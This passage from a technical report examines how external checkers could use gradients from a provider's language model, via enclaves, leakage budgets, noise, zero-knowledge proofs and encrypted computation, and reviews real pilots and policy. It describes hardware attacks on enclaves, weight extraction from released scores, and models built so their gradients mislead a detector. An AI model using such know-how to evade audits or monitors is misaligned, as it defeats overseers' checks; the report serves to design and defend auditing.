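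The provider and the checker each request a report and compare $m$ with the value they expect. To know that value, they need software that produces the same hash whenever anyone rebuilds it from public source code. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, the report proves that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. If the values match, the provider encrypts its weights using $k$ and sends them to the enclave, and the checker does the same with its questions. This happens once, at the start, and according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, attestation adds no delay to individual queries after that.

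Both parties must also approve the code that will run on their secrets, but the provider's code reveals the model's design, and the checker's code may reveal what the checker is looking for. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list would allow harmless operations such as matrix multiplication, but not opening a network connection. A gradient computation should fit this scheme because standard machine-learning libraries use the same kind of open-source operations for the backward pass as for the forward pass.

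Finally, the enclave limits what can leave it. Its operating system has no screen, keyboard or remote login, and its programs can send only the approved result, to recipients the parties have chosen. The measurement covers the software as it was loaded, so an administrator who could log in later could change the software without changing the report. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special control over it. For the hospital's detector, the weights, the gradients and the 96 similarities would stay inside, and one number would come out.

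### The pilots of 2024 and 2025

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used public substitutes for real secrets, with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replacing Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset replacing the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and dataset, and Anthropic and the institute reviewed and signed it. The code then ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor with enclave support.

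The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the code. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a commercial provider would want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the same trial as keeping the weights private to Anthropic and the questions private to the institute. The procedure may well have done so, but the weights and questions were already available for anyone to download.

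*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) links the audit to the answers that users later receive. An enclave runs the auditor's tests on the provider's model, reduces the outcome to an aggregate result, and publishes a signed record containing hashes of the model, the code and the test data. When a user later sends a question, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the record, and signs a statement that ties the answer to the audited model. If every answer came from such an enclave, the provider couldn't secretly swap in a cheaper model.

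Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because the enclaves they chose did not support graphics processors. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave. At that speed, a 200-token reply takes nearly two minutes instead of about one second.

Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7 in their introduction, but that compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the graphics processor. Most of the slowdown came from not using a graphics processor. With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced the speed only from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second, but it needed a machine twice as large, which doubled the hourly price.

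Compressing the model would matter more for gradients than for this audit. A gradient computed from a four-bit copy describes that copy, so a checker would have to test whether it still predicts the original model's mistakes.

### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first pilot in which an organisation put its own secrets at stake, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models, in an enclave. The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

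The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the model's responses.

In the general design, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate scores. In AVERI's evaluation, however, its staff decrypted the model's outputs and graded them, so the text of the replies also left the enclave. These were black-box tests, in which the evaluators judged what the model wrote and received no activations or gradients.

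Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the protection. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, because removing all of Google's proprietary code from the system would have been too much work. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but Google supplied the model, part of the unseen code, the cloud and the attestation service. Intel and NVIDIA supplied the hardware, which made cheating harder, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the announcement's statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" suggests.

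The pilot provides little evidence about overhead. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, much as in 2024. They also mention an example closer to the hospital's situation, MLCommons's MedPerf platform, which tests medical AI on patients' data without moving the data out of the institution that holds them. MedPerf's developers have evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's enclaves.

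### A design that includes gradients

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, produced the proposal closest to what the hospital's checker needs. Alejandro Tlaie, who had argued for gradient analysis in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, led the work. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an architecture that gives the auditor limited access to the model's internals inside an enclave. The auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, and compute input gradients. Other software restricts and monitors what the auditor takes out.

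*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out a design with the same elements, including a standard interface for measurements and a controlled exit for results. It offers three arrangements that divide trust differently among the parties, so a provider who rejects one might accept another. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

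McCann-Sayles and Verma do not list parameter gradients. Grad Detect and AURORA both rely on them, so neither detector could run through this interface as described. Pour Demain designed the system for audits of whole models, where input gradients are useful, but the best evidence that gradients predict wrong answers concerns parameter gradients.

Giving checkers access to parameter gradients need not expose much more if the gradients never leave the enclave. The interface could offer a function that computes the gradient for one layer, compares it with stored reference gradients and returns only the similarities. The provider would have to approve that function. The reference gradients also come from the provider's weights, so someone would have to build them inside the enclave from labelled examples.

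### The cost of looking inside

Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model on eight H200 graphics processors and recorded activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK government's AI institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption made this 33 to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used, so the company benefits if auditors and providers find the slowdown acceptable. Tinfoil also runs all its own models in enclaves, with the same overhead on every token it serves (Tinfoil, 2026).

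The explanation is convincing because they tested it. Producing one token requires hundreds of separate instructions from the main processor to the graphics processor. vLLM, the software that served the model, normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens has to run its own code at each layer to copy out the activations, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore turns recording off, so every instruction crosses the link between the two processors separately. In an enclave, that traffic is encrypted, which adds a small delay to each crossing.

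| Setup | Time without encryption | Time with encryption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving, with recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Instructions sent one by one | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Instructions sent one by one, activations recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Copying the activations adds little time, since the increase is already 33% without copying. The times in the table apparently come from a different model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate increases for GLM-5.1 of 6.7% for normal serving and 33.4% with activations recorded. The 38% figure may therefore not apply to GLM-5.1.

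Turning off recording makes the model about three and a half times slower even without encryption, a much larger slowdown that appears in the table but not in the percentages. The complete setup takes nearly five times as long as normal, unencrypted serving. An auditor with a few thousand test questions could accept that, but a provider would be reluctant to slow down every answer to doctors so much. Keeping recordings for the layers that the auditor isn't examining would recover some of the speed, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave that for future work.

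OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) advertises only 5 to 7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model. That matches GLM-5.1's figure for normal serving, without a look inside the model. Phala, another company that sells enclave services, measured a 13 to 27% drop in the number of tokens served on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. *The Serialized Bridge*, Phala's study, also attributes the drop to the link between the processors, and Phala's software changes reduced it to single digits. NVIDIA agrees that smaller units of work slow down more. The overhead of an enclave therefore depends heavily on how often the software crosses that link, and a figure measured for ordinary serving is a poor guide to the overhead of a detector that looks inside the model.

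### Running a backward pass

None of the published accounts of these pilots reports a backward pass. The 2024 test and the Gemini evaluations only generated answers, and *Attestable Audits* scored a model's output on standard benchmarks. Pour Demain's measurements cover activations, which the forward pass produces anyway. Its design also includes input gradients, but these remain a proposal.

Enclaves can probably handle backward passes, because companies already train models in them. Tinfoil, working with a company called Workshop Labs, has measured the overhead of post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model, in enclaves. The overhead may be harder to predict. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a personal blog post, reports overheads from 7% to 41 times on the same hardware, with lower overhead for inference than for training spread over several graphics processors.

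Computing a per-query gradient should add less overhead than such training. When several processors train copies of a model on different texts, they have to exchange gradients at every step. A detector that computes one gradient for one question doesn't need this exchange. But a large model split across eight processors would still have to pass intermediate values between them in both directions.

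Memory is a more concrete problem. At eight bits per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 of the roughly 1,130 gigabytes on eight H200s. A full parameter gradient at 16 bits would need almost 1,500 gigabytes more, so it wouldn't fit. The detector could instead work through one layer at a time, computing the gradient, recording the similarities and deleting the gradient before moving on to the layer below.

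Researchers could use an open model, without a provider's cooperation, to measure how much time and memory Grad Detect needs in an enclave and whether 16-bit or compressed weights change its accuracy. A provider deciding whether to offer gradient scores would learn more from that experiment than from another test of ordinary inference.

### From one audit to every answer

The pilots loaded a model, ran a test and shut down, whereas the hospital's checker would have to run all day on questions that arrive one at a time. The slow approval process would matter less, because the two sides could approve the detector once and keep using it until the provider changed the model. But the detector would have to receive each question and keep its reference gradients between questions.

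If the provider already answered questions inside an enclave, the detector could run next to the model. Providers have begun to work toward this, mainly to protect customers' privacy. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to build one, either by using AI chips that support enclaves or by connecting an enclave on the main processor to an AI chip without enclave support.

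Some chips lack that support. Google's AI chips, TPUs, did not have it as of October 2025, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A provider that served answers on such chips could run a second copy of the model in an enclave just for checking. That would require an extra forward pass, and the checker would need proof that the two copies had the same weights.

The Gemini pilot needed one graphics processor, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of protected machines. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could reveal details of a model's design.

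OpenMined and Pour Demain planned to present a proposal for a European pilot at an event in Brussels on 16 November 2026, with staff of the EU's AI Office on the panel. Tlaie, whose design includes input gradients, had moved in September to OpenMined, which ran the Gemini pilot, to lead its work on AI audits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what companies and auditors use, and gradient access is a clear example of that gap.

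### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave reduces how much the provider and the checker need to trust each other, but both have to trust the chip maker. The authenticity of every report depends on the maker's key, and nobody outside the company can inspect the lowest layer of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because everyone who uses the chip gets the same firmware, so the owner of a machine can't give one victim a special version.

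Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that users can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, because a forger who wants to convince everyone has to break every kind of chip used. It also puts the weights at greater risk, because a thief can steal them by breaking any one kind.

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could break its enclave with a device costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The device sits between the server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The memory encryption in these servers always scrambles the same data in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to work out secret keys.

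On an Intel server that passed every check for up-to-date security, researchers extracted a key used to authenticate attestation reports. With it, they could sign reports for software that was not running in an enclave. They also used a report from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI programs without any protection. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. These findings came only weeks after two other attacks (The Hacker News, 2025).

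Intel and AMD replied that enclaves were never meant to withstand attackers with physical access. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue a fix, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix current processors with a software update. They recommend that users check that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from specific processors they know are in safe hands.

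The risks therefore depend heavily on who owns the data centre. If the provider hosts the enclave, its weights are no more exposed to physical attack than before. The checker is at greater risk, because a dishonest provider could read its test questions or forge a report that the approved detector had run on the approved model. If the checker hosts the enclave, the provider's weights are at risk instead. An independent cloud company would be a sensible compromise, since neither side would then have physical access to the machine. The Gemini pilot lacked this independence, because Google was both the provider and the cloud company.

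Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2023 attack that defeated some of AMD's protections with software alone, and a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. For such reasons, *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the technology is very hard to use securely and "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". It advises organisations to adopt enclaves only when the security benefits outweigh the cost of development.

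Mistakes and misuse around the enclave may cause more trouble than compromised chips. Miller describes a recent test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which serves models only from enclaves. A prompt can leak through badly written software inside the enclave, or before it gets there, so the disconnection doesn't show that anyone broke Phala's hardware.

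Even a perfect enclave would release whatever the two parties had approved. If that included the full gradient, the checker would receive everything the gradient reveals about the question and the weights. A single score is safer, but hidden code limited to arithmetic could still write part of a weight into the score's last few digits.

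## Proofs, encryption, noise and releasing less

Enclaves require both sides to trust a chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Other safeguards reduce what the provider releases, or rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. In the simplest, the provider keeps the gradient and releases a score.

### What a score gives away

Grad Detect uses cosine similarity to compare each layer's gradient with three reference gradients. Kamat and colleagues chose this measure because it ignores a gradient's overall size, which varies with text length and other factors. For a model with 28 layers, the comparison gives 84 numbers, or 168 bytes at 16 bits each. The full gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, 83 million times as much.

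The size of the scores sets a hard limit on how much they can leak about the weights, however cleverly someone chooses the questions. A hospital that checks 1,000 answers a day would receive 61 megabytes of scores a year, while an output layer of 131 million weights takes up 262 megabytes. If the provider also runs the final classifier and sends only a yes-or-no flag, a year of flags comes to 46 kilobytes. A flag also has no spare digits where malicious code could hide part of a weight.

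But some secrets are small. The hidden-state width that Carlini and colleagues extracted from OpenAI's models fits in two bytes. An attacker may also need only a rough copy of one layer, which takes far fewer bits than an exact copy.

A score can also confirm a guess about a patient. Suppose someone has the model's weights and the reference gradients, and knows that a doctor asked a standard question about one of 10,000 patients. They can compute the 84 numbers for the question with each patient's name in it and look for a match. Even a single 16-bit score has 65,536 possible values, so it could narrow the list to a few names, while a flag would typically leave thousands.

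The reference gradients must stay with the provider or in protected hardware. They are averages of full-size gradients from the provider's weights, so sharing them would reveal much of what the score was meant to withhold. Letting the checker supply its own references is no safer. If a reference has a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere, the score is the gradient's entry at that position divided by the gradient's length. With three references per layer, a checker could read 4,096 entries of a layer's gradient by asking the same question about 1,400 times.

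Attackers can also use a score to guide their attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with filters' confidence scores. A flag gives less guidance because it changes only when the text crosses the cut-off, but an attacker who finds a text near the cut-off can still test small changes to it.

### Limits and leakage budgets

RAND's *Model Extraction* lists query limits among the safeguards against copying a model. A per-account limit does little to stop someone with many accounts. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude averaged fewer than 700 queries per account, based on figures in PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A checker with a contract is easier to limit because the provider knows who it is, though two checkers could still pool what they receive.

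A leakage budget limits the total information released instead of the number of requests. Suppose the provider limits each checker to 2.6 megabytes, which is 1% of the size of the output layer. The hospital's checker would use up this budget in 16 days at 168 bytes per answer, or in 57 years if it received only a one-bit flag per answer. A single full gradient would be thousands of times larger than the whole budget.

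Bytes are an imperfect measure of how much gradients reveal, however. A thousand gradients for the same prompt and target reveal no more than one, while a few thousand for varied prompts can reveal the whole output layer. The provider would have to give more weight to the releases that help an attacker most, which requires knowing the best attack.

The counter also needs protection. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) is an inventor's draft proposal to the IETF, which sets many internet standards. It lists gradients among what an attacker might use to reconstruct a model. Its central principle is that "computation is not authority to release". A protected machine may compute a gradient or score, but the result stays inside until a separate check confirms that the recipient has enough budget left. The system deducts from the budget before releasing the result, so that two simultaneous requests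 can't use the same allowance.

Das emphasizes rollback, in which an attacker restores an old copy of the machine, including the old counter value. A checker that had used all 100 of its releases could then get 100 more. To prevent this, the counter must be stored where a restored copy can't overwrite it. Every other way for data to leave the machine, such as debugging tools and shared memory, needs the same control.

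The draft is one person's informational proposal, and the IETF describes such drafts as work in progress. Its sample code keeps the counter in an ordinary database, which Das acknowledges is no substitute for protected hardware. In August 2026, Das declared patent interests in the design (*Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction*) and could profit if others adopt it. But the problem it addresses is real, and a provider could adopt the basic idea without waiting for a standard.

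### Adding noise to the score

As well as using differential privacy in training, a provider can apply it to a released score by adding noise. Let $M$ be a procedure that produces a noisy result, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs that differ only in the data to be protected. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

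Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the examples below. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing the protected data can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, which is very little protection.

If the aim is to hide the doctor's question from the checker, $x$ and $x'$ can be any two questions. The provider could then send the true flag with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and the opposite flag otherwise. The table shows the effect on a detector that catches 77% of wrong answers and clears 77% of right ones, on a day when 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

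| $\varepsilon$ | Flags sent unchanged | Wrong answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 38 | 219 |
| 3 | 95% | 37 | 243 |
| 1 | 73% | 31 | 356 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 26 | 462 |

At $\varepsilon = 3$ the detector works almost as well as before, but one flag can still change the odds between two possible questions by a factor of 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the question is well protected, but the flag is barely better than chance. Privacy losses also add up, so ten flags about the same patient, each at $\varepsilon = 1$, have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 10.

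Noise works better for protecting people whose records went into the reference gradients. If the provider caps the length of each gradient at 1 and averages 1,000 of them, replacing one person's record moves the average by at most 0.002, so the provider needs much less noise to hide any one person's contribution than to hide a whole question.

Neither use protects the model's weights, because noise that hides one patient averages out over many. Suppose a model has a single weight, 0.6, and gives each patient a score of 0.6 if they have a certain condition and 0 otherwise. Because scores could in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the provider protects each patient at $\varepsilon = 1$ by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. A single noisy score then reveals very little about whether that patient has the condition. But someone who knows that half of all patients have it can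 average 20,000 noisy scores and double the result. This gives them the weight with a typical error of 0.02, while each patient still has the promised protection. The hospital would produce that many scores in 20 days.

The provider could apply the definition to the weights themselves, so that $x$ and $x'$ are two different models. Each score would then weaken the same protection. After 1,000 scores at $\varepsilon = 1$, simply adding the losses gives $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, which is no practical guarantee. Much stronger noise would avoid this, but the scores would then reveal little about how the model works, which is what the checker wants to learn from them.

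### Proving that a result is genuine

A checker that receives only a score, especially a noisy one, can't easily tell whether the provider computed it honestly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, meaning that the right program ran on the right input, from confidentiality. Zero-knowledge proofs provide integrity without exposing the weights to the checker.

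The provider first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the weights that binds the provider to them without revealing them. Later it sends a result with a proof that the committed weights produce it. The checker accepts a true result, has a negligible chance of accepting a false one, and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the result reveals.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose the provider says that $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, each 4,096 by 4,096. Recomputing $C$ takes 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes 50 million. If the numbers in $r$ come from a large enough range, the test will almost certainly fail when even one entry of $C$ is wrong. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate random test, called sumcheck,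 and combine it with commitments so that the checker never sees the matrices. For functions such as softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, the provider proves that the function's inputs and outputs match entries in public tables. These proofs use whole numbers, so they apply to a rounded copy of the model.

ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), lets an outsider choose a function of a model's weights and training data. The developer returns the function's value with a proof, and the outsider learns only that value and the model's architecture. The function could compute a gradient score if it included a backward pass. ZKAudit can also prove that a developer trained the model as declared, but not that the training data were free of tampering. The training proof took 328 seconds per step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

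That figure appears in a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Their method proves a language model's loss on texts an auditor chooses. The developer must commit to the weights before seeing the texts, so it can't adjust the model to do well on them. For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in less than half a second.

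At 131 seconds each, 1,000 proofs a day would keep two A100 graphics processors busy. That is surprisingly little hardware, but Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof for a working model. They added up timings for separate operations on artificial numbers, and estimated some of them from measurements at other sizes. For the smaller models, more than half the time went on softmax inside attention, where the work grows with the square of the text's length. Patient notes four times as long would need 16 times as much softmax work. The developer also sees the auditor's texts, so the auditor can't safely reuse them.

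*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. The later figure of 13 billion parameters is closer to that size, but frontier models are much larger still.

### Has anyone proved a backward pass?

Liang and colleagues left out the backward pass because they considered it impractical to prove every backward pass in a long training run. A reliability checker needs a proof of only one per question, and researchers have already proved single backward passes for fairly large language models.

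*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged, were computed correctly. Each proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass through every layer, and the update. For one training example on a single A100, proving took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Creating the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, and checking took under four seconds. Grad Detect takes 92 milliseconds per question on a 3-billion-parameter model, so proving each of its scores might take over a thousand times as long as computing it.

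This scale is useful for occasional audits of medium-sized models, but not for checking every answer from a frontier model. The method also doesn't yet prove a gradient score. LoRA needs gradients only for the small matrices it adds, while Grad Detect uses the gradient of a large original matrix in each layer. A proof for Grad Detect would have to cover that gradient and its similarity to each reference.

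The addition may be fairly cheap, because the provider never has to write out the whole gradient. As with any plain matrix multiplication, the gradient is $Z^\top D$, where $Z$ holds the layer's inputs and $D$ the loss's sensitivities to its outputs, with one row per token. Cosine similarity to a reference $R$ requires only two numbers from it, apart from the length of $R$:

$$\langle Z^\top D,\, R\rangle = \sum_t z_t^\top R\, d_t, \qquad \lVert Z^\top D\rVert^2 = \sum_{s,t} (z_s \cdot z_t)(d_s \cdot d_t)$$

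where $z_t$ and $d_t$ are the rows for token $t$. For a question of 100 tokens, the second sum has 10,000 terms, while the gradient of one such matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million entries. Nobody appears to have built a proof this way, but it follows directly from the methods that Liao and colleagues use for matrix products.

The hospital wouldn't need a proof for every score. The provider could commit to all 1,000 scores each evening, and the checker could then pick ten at random and ask for proofs. If the provider had faked 5% of the scores, the checker would have a 40% chance of catching a fake on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. If each proof took as long as it did for the 13-billion-parameter model, ten would take a little over two hours, including the commitments.

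A proof can't show that the gradients are informative. Wang and colleagues trained models whose true gradients point to irrelevant words, and every proof would still verify for such a model. A proof about the score also doesn't show that the same model answered the doctor, unless the provider proves the answer against the same commitment.

Proofs of training might also help a provider show that it hadn't fine-tuned a model on a checker's test questions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar proof, which ties a fine-tuned model to a public starting model and a committed set of training data.

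### Computing on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider run its model on a question it can't read. The checker encrypts the question, and the provider computes on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the checker can decrypt. This does little to keep the doctor's question private, because the provider has already seen it to answer it. It would help a checker that wants to keep its labelled test questions secret.

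The encryption scheme commonly used for language models supports only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around, so functions such as softmax have to be approximated by polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. A wider range requires a more complicated polynomial, so a few unusually large activations can slow down the whole computation. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further computation, and restoring that capacity is slow.

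Running times have fallen quickly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a 128-token input through Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds on one H100 graphics processor with their open-source system, Themis. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described a system that took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for an input of the same length. That system took 25 seconds to run BERT-Base, a much smaller model, on one A100, compared with 602 seconds reported for a system from 2025.

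These are times for one forward pass over the input. A detector like Grad Detect doesn't generate text, so it avoids the many extra passes needed to write a 200-token answer. Neither team ran an encrypted backward pass, but if one took as long as a forward pass, as it roughly does without encryption, a score for a short question might take about three minutes on one H100. It would probably take longer, because the backward pass multiplies more encrypted numbers together and also needs polynomials for the derivatives.

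Encryption also creates new risks for the provider. In the system by Fan and colleagues, the user converts tokens into their numerical representations before encrypting them, so the provider has to hand over its embedding table. In models that use the same matrix for input and output, this also reveals the output layer. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't try to protect them. A provider that can't read the questions also can't tell whether someone has chosen them to extract weights or find a jailbreak. The checker has to trust the provider to run the right computation, because encryption alone doesn't prove that the provider did so.

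Secure multi-party computation lets several parties, such as a provider and a checker, compute a joint result without learning anything about one another's inputs beyond what the result reveals (*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025). In the simplest version, each party splits its secrets into random-looking shares. For example, a provider could split a weight of 7 into 19 and −12, keep one share and give the checker the other. Each party can add the shares it holds without help, but multiplying or comparing secrets usually requires the parties to exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance.

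Those messages make the method slow. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), older systems needed five to eight minutes per token for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and one system for smaller models exchanged about 285 gigabytes. Newer systems use graphics processors, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made one of the fastest 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast and cut its communication by 9 to 16%. But its design hides only the user's input unless the operators also split the weights into shares, and it assumes that the two servers don't collude. Collusion would be unlikely if the provider and the checker each ran one server, because they have opposing interests. The security proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so it wouldn't hold if either of them broke the rules.

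Both kinds of encrypted computation protect the inputs but not the result. If the agreed result is a set of 84 similarities, the checker receives the same 84 numbers as it would without encryption. These numbers accumulate in the same way, so the provider would still need a budget.

### The options side by side

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that enclaves on H100 processors reduced the rate of ordinary inference by 4 to 8%. The cryptographic methods avoid trusting the chip, but they currently take hundreds or thousands of times as much computation. The times in the table come from different models, texts and machines, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

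| Option | What the checker learns | What the provider risks | Measured or estimated cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parameter gradient | The gradient and much of what it reveals about the question | Loss of the output layer after a few thousand varied prompts, and perhaps deeper layers | One backward pass and 14 GB per question at 7 billion parameters | Technically simple; no major provider is known to offer it |
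| 84 similarities | How the question compares with the references in each layer | Slow leakage of weights, and confirmation of guesses about questions | One backward pass and 168 bytes | Laboratory tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters |
| One flag | Whether the answer is likely to be wrong | At most one bit per question | One backward pass and one bit | Same laboratory tests |
| Leakage budget | The agreed release, until the budget runs out | Pooled results, a reset counter or a badly chosen unit | Little extra computation | Query limits are common; protected budgets are a proposal |
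| Differential privacy for flags | A flag that is sometimes false | Weights still leak through averages | At $\varepsilon = 1$, 7 fewer errors caught and 137 more false alarms per 1,000 answers | Established mathematics, but untested with Grad Detect |
| Proof of a forward pass | A genuine result and the architecture | Disclosure of the architecture and whatever the result reveals | 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters | Timings of separate operations |
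| Proof of a backward pass | A genuine gradient-derived score, if someone builds it | The same as for a forward pass | 249 seconds plus 554 for commitments at 13 billion parameters | Demonstrated for fine-tuning steps only |
| Homomorphic encryption | The decrypted result, and the embedding table in some designs | Questions it can't screen for attacks | 94.5 seconds for a 128-token forward pass at 8 billion parameters | Research prototypes without a backward pass |
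| Multi-party computation | The agreed result | Collusion or rule-breaking, and whatever the result reveals | Five to eight minutes per token at 7 billion parameters in older systems | Research prototypes |
| Secure enclave | The approved result | Broken hardware or careless approval of code | 4–8% for ordinary inference, more when looking inside the model | Pilots with outside evaluators, none with gradients |

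## Rules, expert judgements and current practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists gradients among the things a provider may have to share with the people who test its models. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess their most capable models for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with building biological weapons. In Appendix 3.4, they promise the testing teams "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

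### Whether the Code covers outside evaluators

Commentators disagree about whether Appendix 3.4 covers external evaluators. Apollo Research describes it as a rule about access for "in-house evaluators", while Charnock and colleagues apply it to external ones.

The Code's wording supports Charnock and colleagues. In Appendix 3.5, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test the model as well, and to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Appendix 3.4 also lets signatories accept external evaluators' assurances that they have enough staff, which would be unnecessary if the appendix covered only employees. Outside evaluators therefore have as strong a claim to gradients as the provider's own staff.

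A signatory doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The second is when the signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets.

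Signatories also agree in Appendix 3.5 not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This protects secret test questions, which is one of the checker's worries, but makes it harder for a provider to notice an evaluator choosing inputs to extract the weights. The provider could still count requests, or ask for permission to screen them before it agrees to release gradients.

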